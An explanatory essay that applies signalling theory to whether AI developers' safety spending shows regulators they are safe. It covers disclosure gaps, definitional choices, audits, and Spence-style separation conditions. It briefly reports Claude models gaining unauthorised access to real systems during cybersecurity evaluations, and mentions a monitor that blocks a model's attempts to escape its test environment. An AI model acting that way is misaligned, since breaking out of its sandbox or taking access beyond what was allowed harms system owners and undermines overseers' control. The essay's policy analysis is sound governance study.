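# Does a developer's past safety spending show regulators that it is safe?

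## What does it mean to treat safety spending as a signal?

Companies that build advanced AI systems often cite their safety spending when a government asks why it should trust them. Judging how much that spending shows is a problem in signalling theory, the part of economics and political science that studies what outsiders can learn from the costly actions of someone who knows more than they do. Inferring safety from spending requires care because developers know that regulators will treat the spending as evidence, and a developer with dangerous systems can spend money on safety too.

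Suppose a developer tells a regulator that it employs 300 people on safety and used a tenth of its computing power for safety work last year. It then asks for leniency, which means lighter treatment by the regulator, such as fewer inspections, faster approval of its next model or a smaller penalty if that model causes harm.

The money in this example pays for research, testing, monitoring and security. Researchers study why a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend and how to train it not to. Testers set the model tasks to find out what harm it could do, and every round of tests uses computing power. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 test runs covering nine models, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Monitoring means watching what models do and stopping dangerous actions. Anthropic,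 the developer of the Claude models, described one such system in August 2026. The Signal, a daily AI newsletter, summarised it as a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to break out of a closed test environment before they run. Security staff keep outsiders from stealing the model.

The regulator has to decide whether to inspect the developer, whether to approve or restrict its next model, and whether to penalise it for past failures. In the United States, the rules for such decisions were unsettled in mid-2026. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that an executive order of 2 June asked companies to submit their models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before general release, a period that lobbying had reportedly cut from 90 days. OpenAI also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models, reportedly at the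 government's request. Outsiders could not easily see how officials judged the models. *How did the government decide OpenAI’s frontier model was safe to release* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), points to a TechCrunch article on the lack of transparency. A developer that does not know what evidence will count has good reason to offer whatever is most visible, such as a large safety budget.

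### Types and signals

A developer knows things about its own safety that the regulator does not, such as whether its managers have overruled safety staff and which test results it left out of the public report. Signalling theory calls this private information the developer's *type*. Simple models include only two types, safe and unsafe. A developer is safe if its systems and practices keep risk within what the regulator would accept, whether or not anyone is watching.

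Those models also simplify by treating type as fixed. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure rival states about its use of powerful AI, Patell and Guest warn that type can change when the people who make the decisions change. Companies have the same problem. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists recent departures from OpenAI that include its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and two people who had earlier led alignment or safety teams. What OpenAI spent on safety under those people is weaker evidence about the company now.

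A signal is an observable action from which outsiders infer what type of developer they are dealing with. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, counts many things as possible signals, including audits that a developer agrees to, scores that it publishes, press releases, and even things it visibly fails to do. Developers cannot choose which of these things outsiders will interpret as signals. Rosenstock also argues that once people reward a signal whether or not the thing it indicates is present, reward-seeking gradually weakens the connection between the two.

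The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, for example, describes online labour platforms where freelancers could mark themselves, free of charge, as available for new work. At first the mark was informative, and workers who claimed high availability received more invitations from employers. Eventually 88.6% of workers claimed to be available for 30 or more hours a week, however busy they were, and they accepted invitations barely more often than workers who claimed less.

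Safety spending might be a credible signal because it costs money. But *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) says that signalling works only through behaviour that carries "real net costs when faked". An unsafe developer bears no net cost if it pays for a safety team and receives leniency worth more than the team costs. Whether spending distinguishes safe developers from unsafe ones therefore depends on what each of them pays and gains.

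Most past spending is a sunk cost, which means the developer cannot recover the money. Salaries already paid and hours of computing already used are sunk. But a developer that bought chips for safety work can switch them to training its next product at any time, so a claim about the share of computing power "devoted" to safety may describe a cost that is not sunk.

### Caring, ability and actual safety

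A regulator who hears about the 300 staff might conclude that the developer cares about safety, that it can make its systems safe, or that its systems are safe. Evidence for one of these conclusions can be poor evidence for another.

The first two correspond roughly to the parts of a definition that Rosenstock takes from the philosopher Karen Jones. Jones considers someone trustworthy in a given domain if she is competent in it and would treat the fact that others are counting on her as a compelling reason to act as they expect. Competence here means the same as ability, and treating others' reliance as a reason to act is close to caring. Rosenstock thinks outsiders can look for competence in past performance and in what a system can visibly do. Intentions are harder to assess because nobody can observe them directly.

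Safety spending is most directly evidence that a developer cares about safety, because management could have used the money for something else. But the developer may have had other motives. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller safety frameworks as compliance deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. The institute judged that these documents still had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The effort was real and visible, but a wish to comply with the law explains its timing at least as well as concern about risk does.

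Even a capable developer may not be safe, because skilled people with large budgets can still only use the methods that exist. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that many leading models now score so highly on routine cybersecurity tests that the tests no longer measure what the models can do. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at the networking company Cisco, told Axios that if every model scores 95%, companies may be training on the test. A developer could therefore spend heavily on running these tests conscientiously and still not learn whether its model is dangerous.

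Anthropic's experience in 2026 illustrates the gap between safety spending and actual safety. The Signal recounts that on 30 July Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Safety budgets pay for this kind of testing. Even if we accept that Anthropic cared and that its staff were able, we can still count the incidents as safety failures.

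Outsiders would need to know much more than a developer's safety budget. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage writes that they should have high confidence that the developer will not accidentally cause or enable a catastrophe, including by letting someone steal its technology through lax security. They should also be confident that its statements about risks and about how people use its systems are complete and accurate, that it is not planning deliberate harm, and that they would see any change of plan early enough to act. A figure for staff or computing power is indirect evidence about accidents and theft, but almost no evidence about whether the developer's statements are true. Brundage considers it inherently difficult to give outsiders this assurance, partly because AI has so many uses and partly because the information they would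 need may expose trade secrets, private data or security weaknesses.

### Four kinds of costly signal

Safety spending is only one of several ways to gain credibility. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two that state leaders can use. They can tie their hands by committing publicly to something, so that they will suffer at home if they do not follow through, or they can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops.

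Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, observed that these two differ both in when the sender pays and in whether the payment depends on what the sender does later. Combining these properties gives four mechanisms. Fearon had named two, and Quek called the others installment costs and reducible costs. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a report for CSET, and the examples in the table are theirs.

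| Kind | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: it falls due only if the sender breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, once or repeatedly | No | Sustained verification of AI systems |
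| Reducible costs | At once | Yes: the sender can offset part of the cost by keeping its word | Investment in models that people can interpret more easily |

A developer that publicly promises to withhold any model that fails a test ties its hands, because it would lose reputation or customers, or pay a penalty, if it released the model anyway. Keeping the promise only delays the release. Building a testing facility doesn't create the same deterrent, since the money is already spent and releasing an untested model is as profitable as it was before. If regulators can learn anything from the spending, it is from the developer's willingness to pay for the facility.

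Unlike sunk costs, installment costs fall in the future, so the sender may stop paying them. A developer that plans to monitor its models for ten years, for example, could cut the monitoring team in the second year. Quek points out that when the sender can stop paying, it may also need to tie its hands.

Reducible costs are the least intuitive of the four. Quek's example is a government that builds bomb shelters. The shelters cost money now but would make a war less damaging, so the government's threat to fight becomes more believable. Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, can work in the same way. A developer that funds it early makes its promised safety checks cheaper, but those savings offset its spending only if it carries out the checks.

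Real signals usually combine several kinds. In Quek's analysis, building a nuclear base abroad is a sunk cost and maintaining it is an installment cost. Similarly, building a safety laboratory is a sunk cost for a developer, and running it is an installment cost. If the chief executive has publicly promised to obey the laboratory's findings, it also ties the developer's hands. A single figure for "investment in safety" combines these kinds of signal without distinguishing them.

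Quek also tested how people respond to signals, in survey experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read about an imaginary country threatening war over territory and rated how likely it was to carry out the threat. The signal cost the country 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. With sunk costs, tied hands and installment costs, only the high cost raised credibility. Reducible costs raised credibility at both the low and high levels. The experiments measured what observers believe, which may differ from what they ought to believe. In an earlier game experiment of his, players he had assigned high resolve were more likely to sink costs, so the spending carried information, but their opponents were just as likely to give way without the signal as with it.

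### From states in crisis to companies under regulation

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner wrote mainly about preventing misperception between governments, but one of their three case studies is about companies that release large language models. It compares OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a document on the model's risks and testing, with Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similar product. They counted the delay as an installment cost, because Anthropic gave up future revenue, and thought it made the company's safety commitments more credible. Anthropic made a similar decision in April 2026, when it published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected partners, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, also called a pause by OpenAI in August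 2026 a positive sign, though Axios added that there was no assurance that either company would take enough time before its next release.

The report counts sunk costs as signals because they are "priced in from the start", so the sender cannot claim credit now and put off paying. Its main example, large testing facilities, is a natural one because a company indifferent to safety would have had better uses for the money, and the facility is useful whatever the motive for building it. Its other example, licensing and registration requirements, is weaker. If the law makes every developer pay, the payment does not show which of them would have paid by choice. The report's general definition also fits sunk costs badly. It describes a costly signal as one for which the sender pays a price if it backs down, but a developer that has built a testing facility has paid the same amount whether it backs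 down or not.

Patell and Guest are much more sceptical. In their setting, a state may become so powerful that no one could punish it afterwards. An aggressive state would gain more than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive attack in the meantime, so it would always be willing to copy the restrained state's sunk costs. The argument applies only partly to a company, because a regulator can normally still punish it later. But an unsafe developer still has an incentive to copy a safe one, because it has more to fear from an inspection and so may value leniency more.

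The scheme of four kinds was built for states in a crisis, so applying it to firms that face regulators extends it. The underlying idea does suit markets, since Fearon adapted it from the economist Michael Spence, whose 1973 model treated education as a signal to employers. But a regulator can demand documents and send inspectors, which a rival state usually cannot. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* also cautions that commercial actors may think about costs differently from governments. Spence's model assumed that education did not make workers more productive, so its only use was as a signal. Safety spending, however, often pays for itself in part. Security protects a developer's own property, and testing can improve its product, so the developer would have spent some of the money even with no regulator watching.

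The crisis models also leave out the possibility that the sender does not know the fact it is supposed to signal. A leader deciding whether to bluff knows whether she is willing to fight, and her signal only has to reveal this. But a developer whose tests have fallen behind its models may not know whether its own system is safe. If it does not know, a regulator cannot find out from its spending.

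## What can outsiders see of developers' safety spending?

Outsiders mostly don't know how much developers spend on safety, which a regulator would need to know before weighing that spending. No developer appears to have published an audited figure. The most detailed figure available comes from Anthropic and covers the company's use of computing power during a single week.

### What the developers have published

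Anthropic's post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) disclosed how much of the company's computing power went to safety. The post proposes three measures to help the public follow AI development inside companies, including how a company divides its computing power. From 13 to 20 July, 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). This included interpretability, evaluations and alignment, which means getting models to behave as their developers intend. Where AI agents were doing the research, the share was 12%. If the agents' work is part of the total, as it seems to be, safety received less than 6% of the remaining computing power.

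These figures may understate the effort. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic counted computing as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) adds that the company called computing power an imperfect measure, because some safety research depends more on skilled people than on chips. The company also acknowledged that AI developers have no standard method for producing comparable numbers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track researchers' time, among other things, which would capture some of the work that computing figures miss.

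Converting the percentage into money takes guesswork. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), but that includes the cost of running Claude for customers. If half of it went to research and the July week was typical, safety work used about $270 million of computing in six months. If research took a quarter, the amount is about $130 million.

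Anthropic confidentially filed a draft stock-market prospectus in June 2026. The draft did not disclose how much the company had spent on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* (2026). Anthropic did tell investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, and that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers.

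Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October, and press coverage of that version has not revealed a safety figure either. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) covers topics ranging from $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases to the founders' planned share sales, but not safety spending. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* gives the company's total headcount as about 5,300, but readers cannot work out from that total how many people work on safety. Anthropic also warned investors that there could be "no assurance that our efforts will be successful" in reducing catastrophic risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

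Even a detailed budget would omit some of what a developer gives up for safety, because forgone revenue is not an expense. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. When a critic questioned the company's record, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited such choices, including the delay of Mythos and very strict filtering of biology requests. Mowshowitz agrees in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that these choices were expensive, though he thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

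Outsiders know less about OpenAI. It also filed confidentially in June 2026, and in December its executives were looking at a listing in 2027, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* (2026). It therefore had no public prospectus to examine. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 did reach the public through the journalist Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. They showed $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs, close to half of which went to Microsoft, but none of these figures isolates safety spending. OpenAI's best-known safety number is its 2023 pledge of a fifth of its computing power, which was a promise about future use and doesn't show what the company spent.

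Even less is public about other developers. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has divided the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into research computing, other computing, staff and everything else. It could not separate staff costs at Anthropic, and it has no safety category for any of the three. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratories belong to much larger businesses, so company-wide totals would be even less help. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes public evidence on how far AI now automates AI research as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases", and the description also fits the evidence on safety spending.

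### Counting publications instead

Budgets are private, so one alternative is to count what each company publishes. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. OpenAI's posts went back to 2016 and Anthropic's to 2021, but DeepMind's index started only in 2023.

Finke gave each title to a Gemini language model, which estimated the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. He rounded the safety probability to a yes or a no, so a title at 55% counted as much as one at 99%. He then used these labels to estimate how each company's safety share changed over time.

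Finke estimated each company's safety share as a curve over time, not as a single percentage. Anthropic's share fell, which surprised him most, while OpenAI's rose and DeepMind's seemed to rise slightly. He concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from its output around 2023, and that someone judging only by recent publications might rank it level with OpenAI.

The count in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* gives a DeepMind paper and a post on a company's front page equal weight, though they represent different amounts of work. OpenAI also seems to set a higher bar for publishing a post than Anthropic does. According to the cross-posted version, the companies' confidence intervals overlap or nearly overlap. The author called the count an accurate measurement of something with a dubious connection to what he wanted to know.

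Readers of that version also pointed out that Anthropic puts many safety posts on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had not searched. He agreed that a second version should include it. Some of the apparent decline could therefore reflect a change in where Anthropic publishes. Another reader noted that the companies publish little of the research that makes their leading models more capable, while DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to those models.

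The second problem is harder to fix because it affects the total number of papers, not just the number counted as safety work. Suppose a company publishes 20 safety papers and 20 others, for a safety share of 50%. If it keeps ten of the other papers secret, its safety share rises to 67% even though its researchers are doing the same work. A regulator who rewarded a high safety share would reward secrecy about capabilities as much as work on safety.

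### The Future of Life Institute's grades

Outsiders can also grade what companies do. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, graded nine developers in its Summer 2026 index. Seven outside experts reviewed evidence gathered up to 3 June and graded each company in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the areas to give each company a score from 0 to 4.3.

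| Developer | Overall grade | Score | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

None of the index's 37 indicators measures budget, headcount or computing power. The closest is probably the one for technical safety research, which tracks publications and so shares some of the weaknesses of Finke's count. The institute chose indicators for which it could find meaningful evidence. It could not assess how much companies spend on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) because companies rarely disclose this.

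The grades depend heavily on disclosure. Ten of the indicators concern information sharing, and one of them records whether a company answered the institute's survey. As the table shows, the five companies that answered took the top five places. Openness may improve a company's grade, or companies with better practices may be more willing to describe them. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have almost identical scores although only one of them answered, so answering can't be the only factor. The institute admits that it struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. For example, its finding that xAI shows "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" could mean that xAI has no such team or that it has not described one.

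The survey includes nine questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams, but the institute cannot check individual answers and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Other parts of the index, such as scores on outside safety benchmarks, records of incidents and investigative journalism, depend less on what companies say about themselves. A regulator can learn something from these about how a developer behaves, but not what it spends on safety.

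### Deciding what counts as safety

Even with a developer's full accounts, an outsider would have to decide which costs to count as safety spending. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to take dangerous actions nobody intended, but also makes it a better product. The developer would pay for most of this training even if it had no interest in safety.

Security raises the same problem, since it protects the developer's own property as well as the public. Enforcing a company's terms of service raises it too. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms, and according to Mint, these probably included rival laboratories training their own models on Claude's responses. Staff who look for such customers might both stop cyberattacks and protect the company's market position.

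Research on AI's effects on society is another borderline case. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) mentions a $200 million commitment to work with governments on studying economic and social change. This research may be valuable, but it would not stop a model from escaping its test environment. Counting it as safety spending would change the total substantially, since the amount is comparable to the rough estimates above for six months of Anthropic's safety computing.

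Some companies may not try to separate safety from their other work. Mint reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told staff in a December 2026 memo that the company would "thread safety and security through everything we do". That could be a good way to run a company, but an accountant could then count almost any cost as safety spending, or count none.

The following invented budget shows how much the definition matters. A developer spends $10 billion a year on research and development.

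| Expense | Annual cost | Which definitions include it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability research | $200 million | Narrow, middle, broad |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | $100 million | Narrow, middle, broad |
| Monitoring models and blocking misuse | $300 million | Middle, broad |
| Security | $400 million | Middle, broad |
| Training models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests | $1 billion | Broad |
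| Everything else | $8 billion | None |

Under the narrow definition, the developer spends $300 million on safety, or 3% of the budget. Under the middle definition it spends $1 billion, or 10%, and under the broad one $2 billion, or 20%. The developer could therefore raise its reported share from 3% to 20% by switching definitions, without hiring anyone or running another test.

A rule for mixed work narrows the range but still leaves room for choice. If the developer follows Anthropic, which left out computing that served safety and capability equally, it excludes the whole $1 billion training cost and reports 10%. If it splits that cost evenly between the two purposes, it reports 15%. When the figure is unaudited, the developer's own staff also judge whether a project serves both purposes equally or leans slightly towards safety.

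The share also depends on the total it is measured against. If the same developer spends another $10 billion on serving customers and measures safety against all its spending, the narrow share drops to 1.5%. Journalists can unintentionally misreport such details. Ghaffary wrote in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that between 6% and 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". But Anthropic's percentages were shares of its research computing and covered research such as alignment and interpretability. A regulator relying on the news report would misunderstand both the activity and the total.

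### Why an unaudited figure is not a costly signal

Safety spending can work as a costly signal only if outsiders can tell that the developer spent the money. In Spence's model of education, employers can see whether an applicant has a degree. If they had to take the applicant's word for it, people without degrees would claim to have them, and employers would learn little from the claim. A safety budget that nobody has checked has the same weakness, because a developer that spent little could easily claim to have spent a lot.

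What outsiders can see matters most with a mimic, an unsafe developer that takes the same visible action as a safe one to be treated as safe. If regulators accept unaudited figures, a mimic can announce a safety team without paying for one.

A developer that makes false statements about its safety spending takes some risk, because employees may expose them and investors can sue over a serious misstatement in a prospectus. A safety figure in a prospectus would therefore deserve more trust than the same figure in a blog post. But a developer can report an impressive number without saying anything false if it defines safety spending broadly enough. The Future of Life Institute also found that at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, leaders' reassuring public messages diverged from the companies' commercial conduct and their positions on legislation.

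An unaudited figure can still be useful. Anthropic's 6% is fairly believable because a company that only wanted to impress regulators could have counted mixed work as safety and published a larger number. If Anthropic keeps publishing the share and uses the same method each time, outsiders will be able to ask about any changes, though they still won't know whether the first figure was right.

To confirm a developer's reported figure, an auditor would need several records, including the developer's written definition of safety work. The developer should set that definition before the year begins, so that it can't choose the most flattering one afterwards. The auditor would also need records of total spending and total computing use to check what share of each went to safety.

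Payroll records would show whom the developer employed, for how long and at what cost. Job titles would not show how much of that time went to safety, because an engineer on a safety team may spend most of the year preparing a product for release. An auditor would have to compare the payroll with time records and interview some of the staff. Invoices and proof of payment would show which outside testers and security contractors the developer hired, for how long and at what cost.

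Compute logs would show an auditor which jobs ran, on how many chips, for how long and for which project. The auditor would need logs for the whole year, or for weeks that the developer did not choose. Project labels can be wrong, so the auditor would also have to look at records such as research plans, code, test results and reports to management. The auditor could then pick some of the largest jobs labelled as safety work and ask the people who ran them what they were trying to find out and what they did with the answer.

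Companies do not normally give outsiders this kind of access. However, Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor its published measures, and it has already let METR, a nonprofit evaluator, review internal data for a report on Anthropic's pace of development, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

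## When would spending separate safe developers from unsafe ones?

Even if an auditor confirms that a developer spent as much on safety as it claimed, the regulator still doesn't know whether an unsafe developer would have spent the same. Heavy spending identifies a safe developer only if an unsafe one would find it too expensive to copy. Spence's model of education gives exact conditions for this.

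### How education can reveal ability

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered an employer who cannot observe how productive applicants are until some time after hiring them. The employer can observe other characteristics, which Spence called *indices* if applicants cannot change them, such as age, and *signals* if they can, such as education. Applicants usually have to give something up to change a signal, as when they put time, effort and money into education.

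Spence's critical assumption was that education costs less for more productive applicants. If it cost everyone the same, all applicants would face the same trade-off between wages and costs, so they would all choose the same amount of education and the employer could not tell them apart.

In Spence's numerical example, a less productive worker is worth 1 to the employer and a more productive worker is worth 2, whatever their education. Getting *y* units of education costs the less productive worker *y* and the more productive worker *y*/2. The employer believes that anyone with at least *y\** units of education is worth 2 and that everyone else is worth 1, and pays wages to match.

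Since the wage changes only at *y\**, nobody has a reason to get more education than that, or to get some but stop short of it. Each applicant therefore compares two options:

- A less productive worker receives 1 without education and 2 − *y\** with it. She goes without if *y\** is greater than 1.
- A more productive worker receives 1 without education and 2 − *y\**/2 with it. She gets the education if *y\** is less than 2.

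Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two types of worker. At 1.5, education would leave the less productive worker with 0.5 instead of 1, while the more productive worker gets 1.25. Once the employer hires people and sees how productive they are, the results confirm the original belief. Economists call this a *separating equilibrium*, a stable outcome in which the two types act differently, so the action reveals the type.

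The same market can settle into a *pooling equilibrium*, in which both types act alike, so the action reveals nothing about which type someone is. Suppose half the applicants are productive, and the employer treats anyone without the education as worth 1 and anyone with it as average, or worth 1.5. If *y\** is less than 0.5, even the less productive workers will get the education, and experience again confirms the employer's belief. Spence noted that jobs can therefore have stable entry requirements that convey no information. A safety team could become such a requirement for AI developers if a developer would look bad without one but no better than the others with one.

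A regulator may also find it harder than an employer to correct a mistaken belief. In Spence's model, the employer eventually learns what each worker can do, but a regulator that rewards safety spending with fewer inspections loses one way to learn whether the developers who spend are safe.

### Two conditions for separation

Suppose a regulator offers leniency to any developer that runs a safety programme of a given size. The programme separates safe developers from unsafe ones if leniency is worth more to safe developers than the programme's net cost to them, and worth less to unsafe developers than its net cost to them. The net cost is what a developer spends on the programme minus any benefit it gets from the programme apart from leniency.

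Spence's applicants all gain the same amount from the higher wage, so as long as education costs the productive ones less, some threshold will separate them from the others. Developers are unlikely to gain the same amount from leniency. Suppose, for illustration, that escaping inspection is worth $40 million to a safe developer and $100 million to an unsafe one, which has more to hide.

If the programme costs both developers the same, no amount of spending identifies the safe one. Both would pay for a programme that costs less than 40. Between 40 and 100, only the unsafe developer would pay, so a regulator that rewarded the spending would exempt the developer it most needs to inspect. Above 100, neither would pay.

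Now suppose that the safe developer recoups two thirds of the cost because the results are worth that much to it. It wants to know what is wrong with its models so that it can fix them. The unsafe developer has no use for the results and recoups nothing.

| Cost of the programme | Net cost to the safe developer | Safe developer's gain from taking part | Unsafe developer's gain from taking part | Who takes part? |
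|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 20 | 40 | Both |
| 110 | 36.7 | 3.3 | −10 | Only the safe developer |
| 130 | 43.3 | −3.3 | −30 | Neither |

The unsafe developer will pay up to 100. The safe developer will pay up to 120, because a third of 120 is 40. So only a programme that costs between 100 and 120 separates them.

A smaller advantage would not have been enough. Leniency is worth only 40% as much to the safe developer as to the unsafe one, so the safe developer's net cost must be less than 40% of the unsafe developer's. That requires it to recoup more than 60% of what it spends. If it recouped only half, it would spend at most 80, and the unsafe developer would be willing to spend that much too.

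The regulator therefore learns little from the size of the programme alone. A programme of 60 doesn't prove good faith, even though it costs more than the safe developer would gain from leniency, because the unsafe developer can copy it at a profit. Once the programme is expensive enough to deter the unsafe developer, spending more doesn't make it more convincing. A programme of 119 separates the two developers no better than one of 101, and costs the safe developer an extra 6 after it recoups its share. Spence made the same point about education, where a higher threshold uses up resources without sorting applicants any better.

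A programme of the right size may not exist. Spence showed that education fails to distinguish people in his example if they can buy only 1 or 3 units, because 1 is too little and 3 is too expensive. Similarly, a developer might have to choose between a small team that costs 60 and a full research institute that costs 150. The unsafe developer would copy the team, and even the safe developer would not pay for the institute.

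Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, which concerns signals between states, points out that a credible signal has to impose a loss on a dishonest sender but not necessarily on an honest one. A safety programme that pays for itself at a safe developer could therefore still be convincing if an unsafe developer would only lose money on it. Yoder thinks such signals are rarer when a state wants to reassure others than when it wants to show that it is willing to fight. The most prominent reassuring actions leave even a well-meaning state more vulnerable, so it may hold back, and a hostile state then has less to imitate. A safe AI developer under pressure from competitors could have the same problem, because if it can afford only a modest programme, an unsafe developer needs to copy only that.

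Reputation, which Spence left out, could help separate safe developers from unsafe ones. He assumed that applicants are numerous and rarely return to the job market, so they have no reputation for honest signalling to protect. But the few companies that build the most advanced AI systems deal with the same regulators repeatedly. If a regulator later discovers that a developer ran a safety programme for show, it may distrust that developer for years. An unsafe developer that expects this has less reason to fund such a programme.

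### Business reasons for safety spending

In the example, the unsafe developer gets only leniency from the programme. This is often unrealistic because companies have ordinary business reasons to spend on safety.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modelled a company that provides a language model to several competing firms, all of which care only about profit. The firms could be travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency may lose business or pay a penalty. The agency can reduce this risk by collecting data and training the model further. The provider can also do safety training, which benefits every agency.

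Let *K* be the total amount of useful safety data behind an agency's chatbot. The agency loses *Ab*/*K*^β to accidents and pays λ for each additional unit of data. Here *b* is the size of the penalty for imperfect training, *A* is how strongly the agency's profit responds to its costs, and β is how quickly accidents decline as data accumulates. If the agency buys any data itself, it continues until another unit costs as much as it saves, which gives

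*K* = (β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

In this formula, *A* is proportional to the size of the market. If β is 1, an agency whose market becomes four times as large will want twice as much safety data, even though it cares no more about safety than before.

The provider also invests in safety, even though it bears no direct losses from accidents in the main version of the economic model. A safer model is worth more to the agencies, so the provider can charge them more for access. It generally invests more when the market is larger and when it has more bargaining power. It may still invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole, because the agencies keep part of the benefit.

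Tsoy's model covers lower-impact errors, such as toxic answers and unqualified advice, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, which limits what we can learn from it about the most serious harms. The same distinction shows why a regulator should be careful with a total for safety spending. A developer may spend heavily to prevent embarrassing answers and do little about the risk that its models help someone attack a power grid. Yoder describes a similar ambiguity between states, where a hostile state would like others to think that its cooperation reflects its aims on the issues they care about most. A developer can likewise present work that it did for its customers as evidence of concern about catastrophe.

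In the numerical example, a small commercial benefit is enough to prevent separation. If the unsafe developer recoups a sixth of the cost, it will pay up to 120, the same as the safe developer. If it recoups a third, it will pay up to 150, so once again there would be a range, from 120 to 150, in which only the unsafe developer is willing to spend. In Spence's own model, too, education that is too productive for its cost attracts everyone and may stop working as a signal.

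So a regulator could learn more from a small safety programme with no commercial use than from a large one that protects trade secrets or improves the product. Testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon, for instance, is unlikely to attract many customers. A developer that would act on the result has a reason to pay for the test, while one that intends to release the model regardless has little use for it. This kind of test comes closer to what the example requires, although a developer might still run it to comply with the law or satisfy an insurer.

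### Rich developers and cheap imitation

A rich company also gives up less by spending a given amount. A $100 million safety programme would have equalled about 1% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. A smaller company might have to delay a product or lay off staff to pay for the same programme.

Suppose the unsafe developer in the example is so rich that each unit of spending feels like half a unit. A programme of 110 then feels like 55, so the developer copies it. To deter it, the regulator would have to require a programme of more than 200. The safe developer would recoup two thirds of that, but the remaining cost of at least 67 would exceed the 40 it would gain. Spending in this case shows which developer is richer. Comparing shares of budgets instead of amounts would help a little, but a large company may also gain more from leniency, since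 each month of delay costs it more revenue.

AI can also make imitation cheaper if it can produce what outsiders accept as evidence. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models applicants who can write an application alone or pay for AI assistance. The employer sees only the finished application. Weaker applicants save more effort by using AI, so they use it for some less ambitious applications that stronger applicants would write alone. Over a certain range, a weak applicant with AI can improve an application more easily than a strong applicant working alone.

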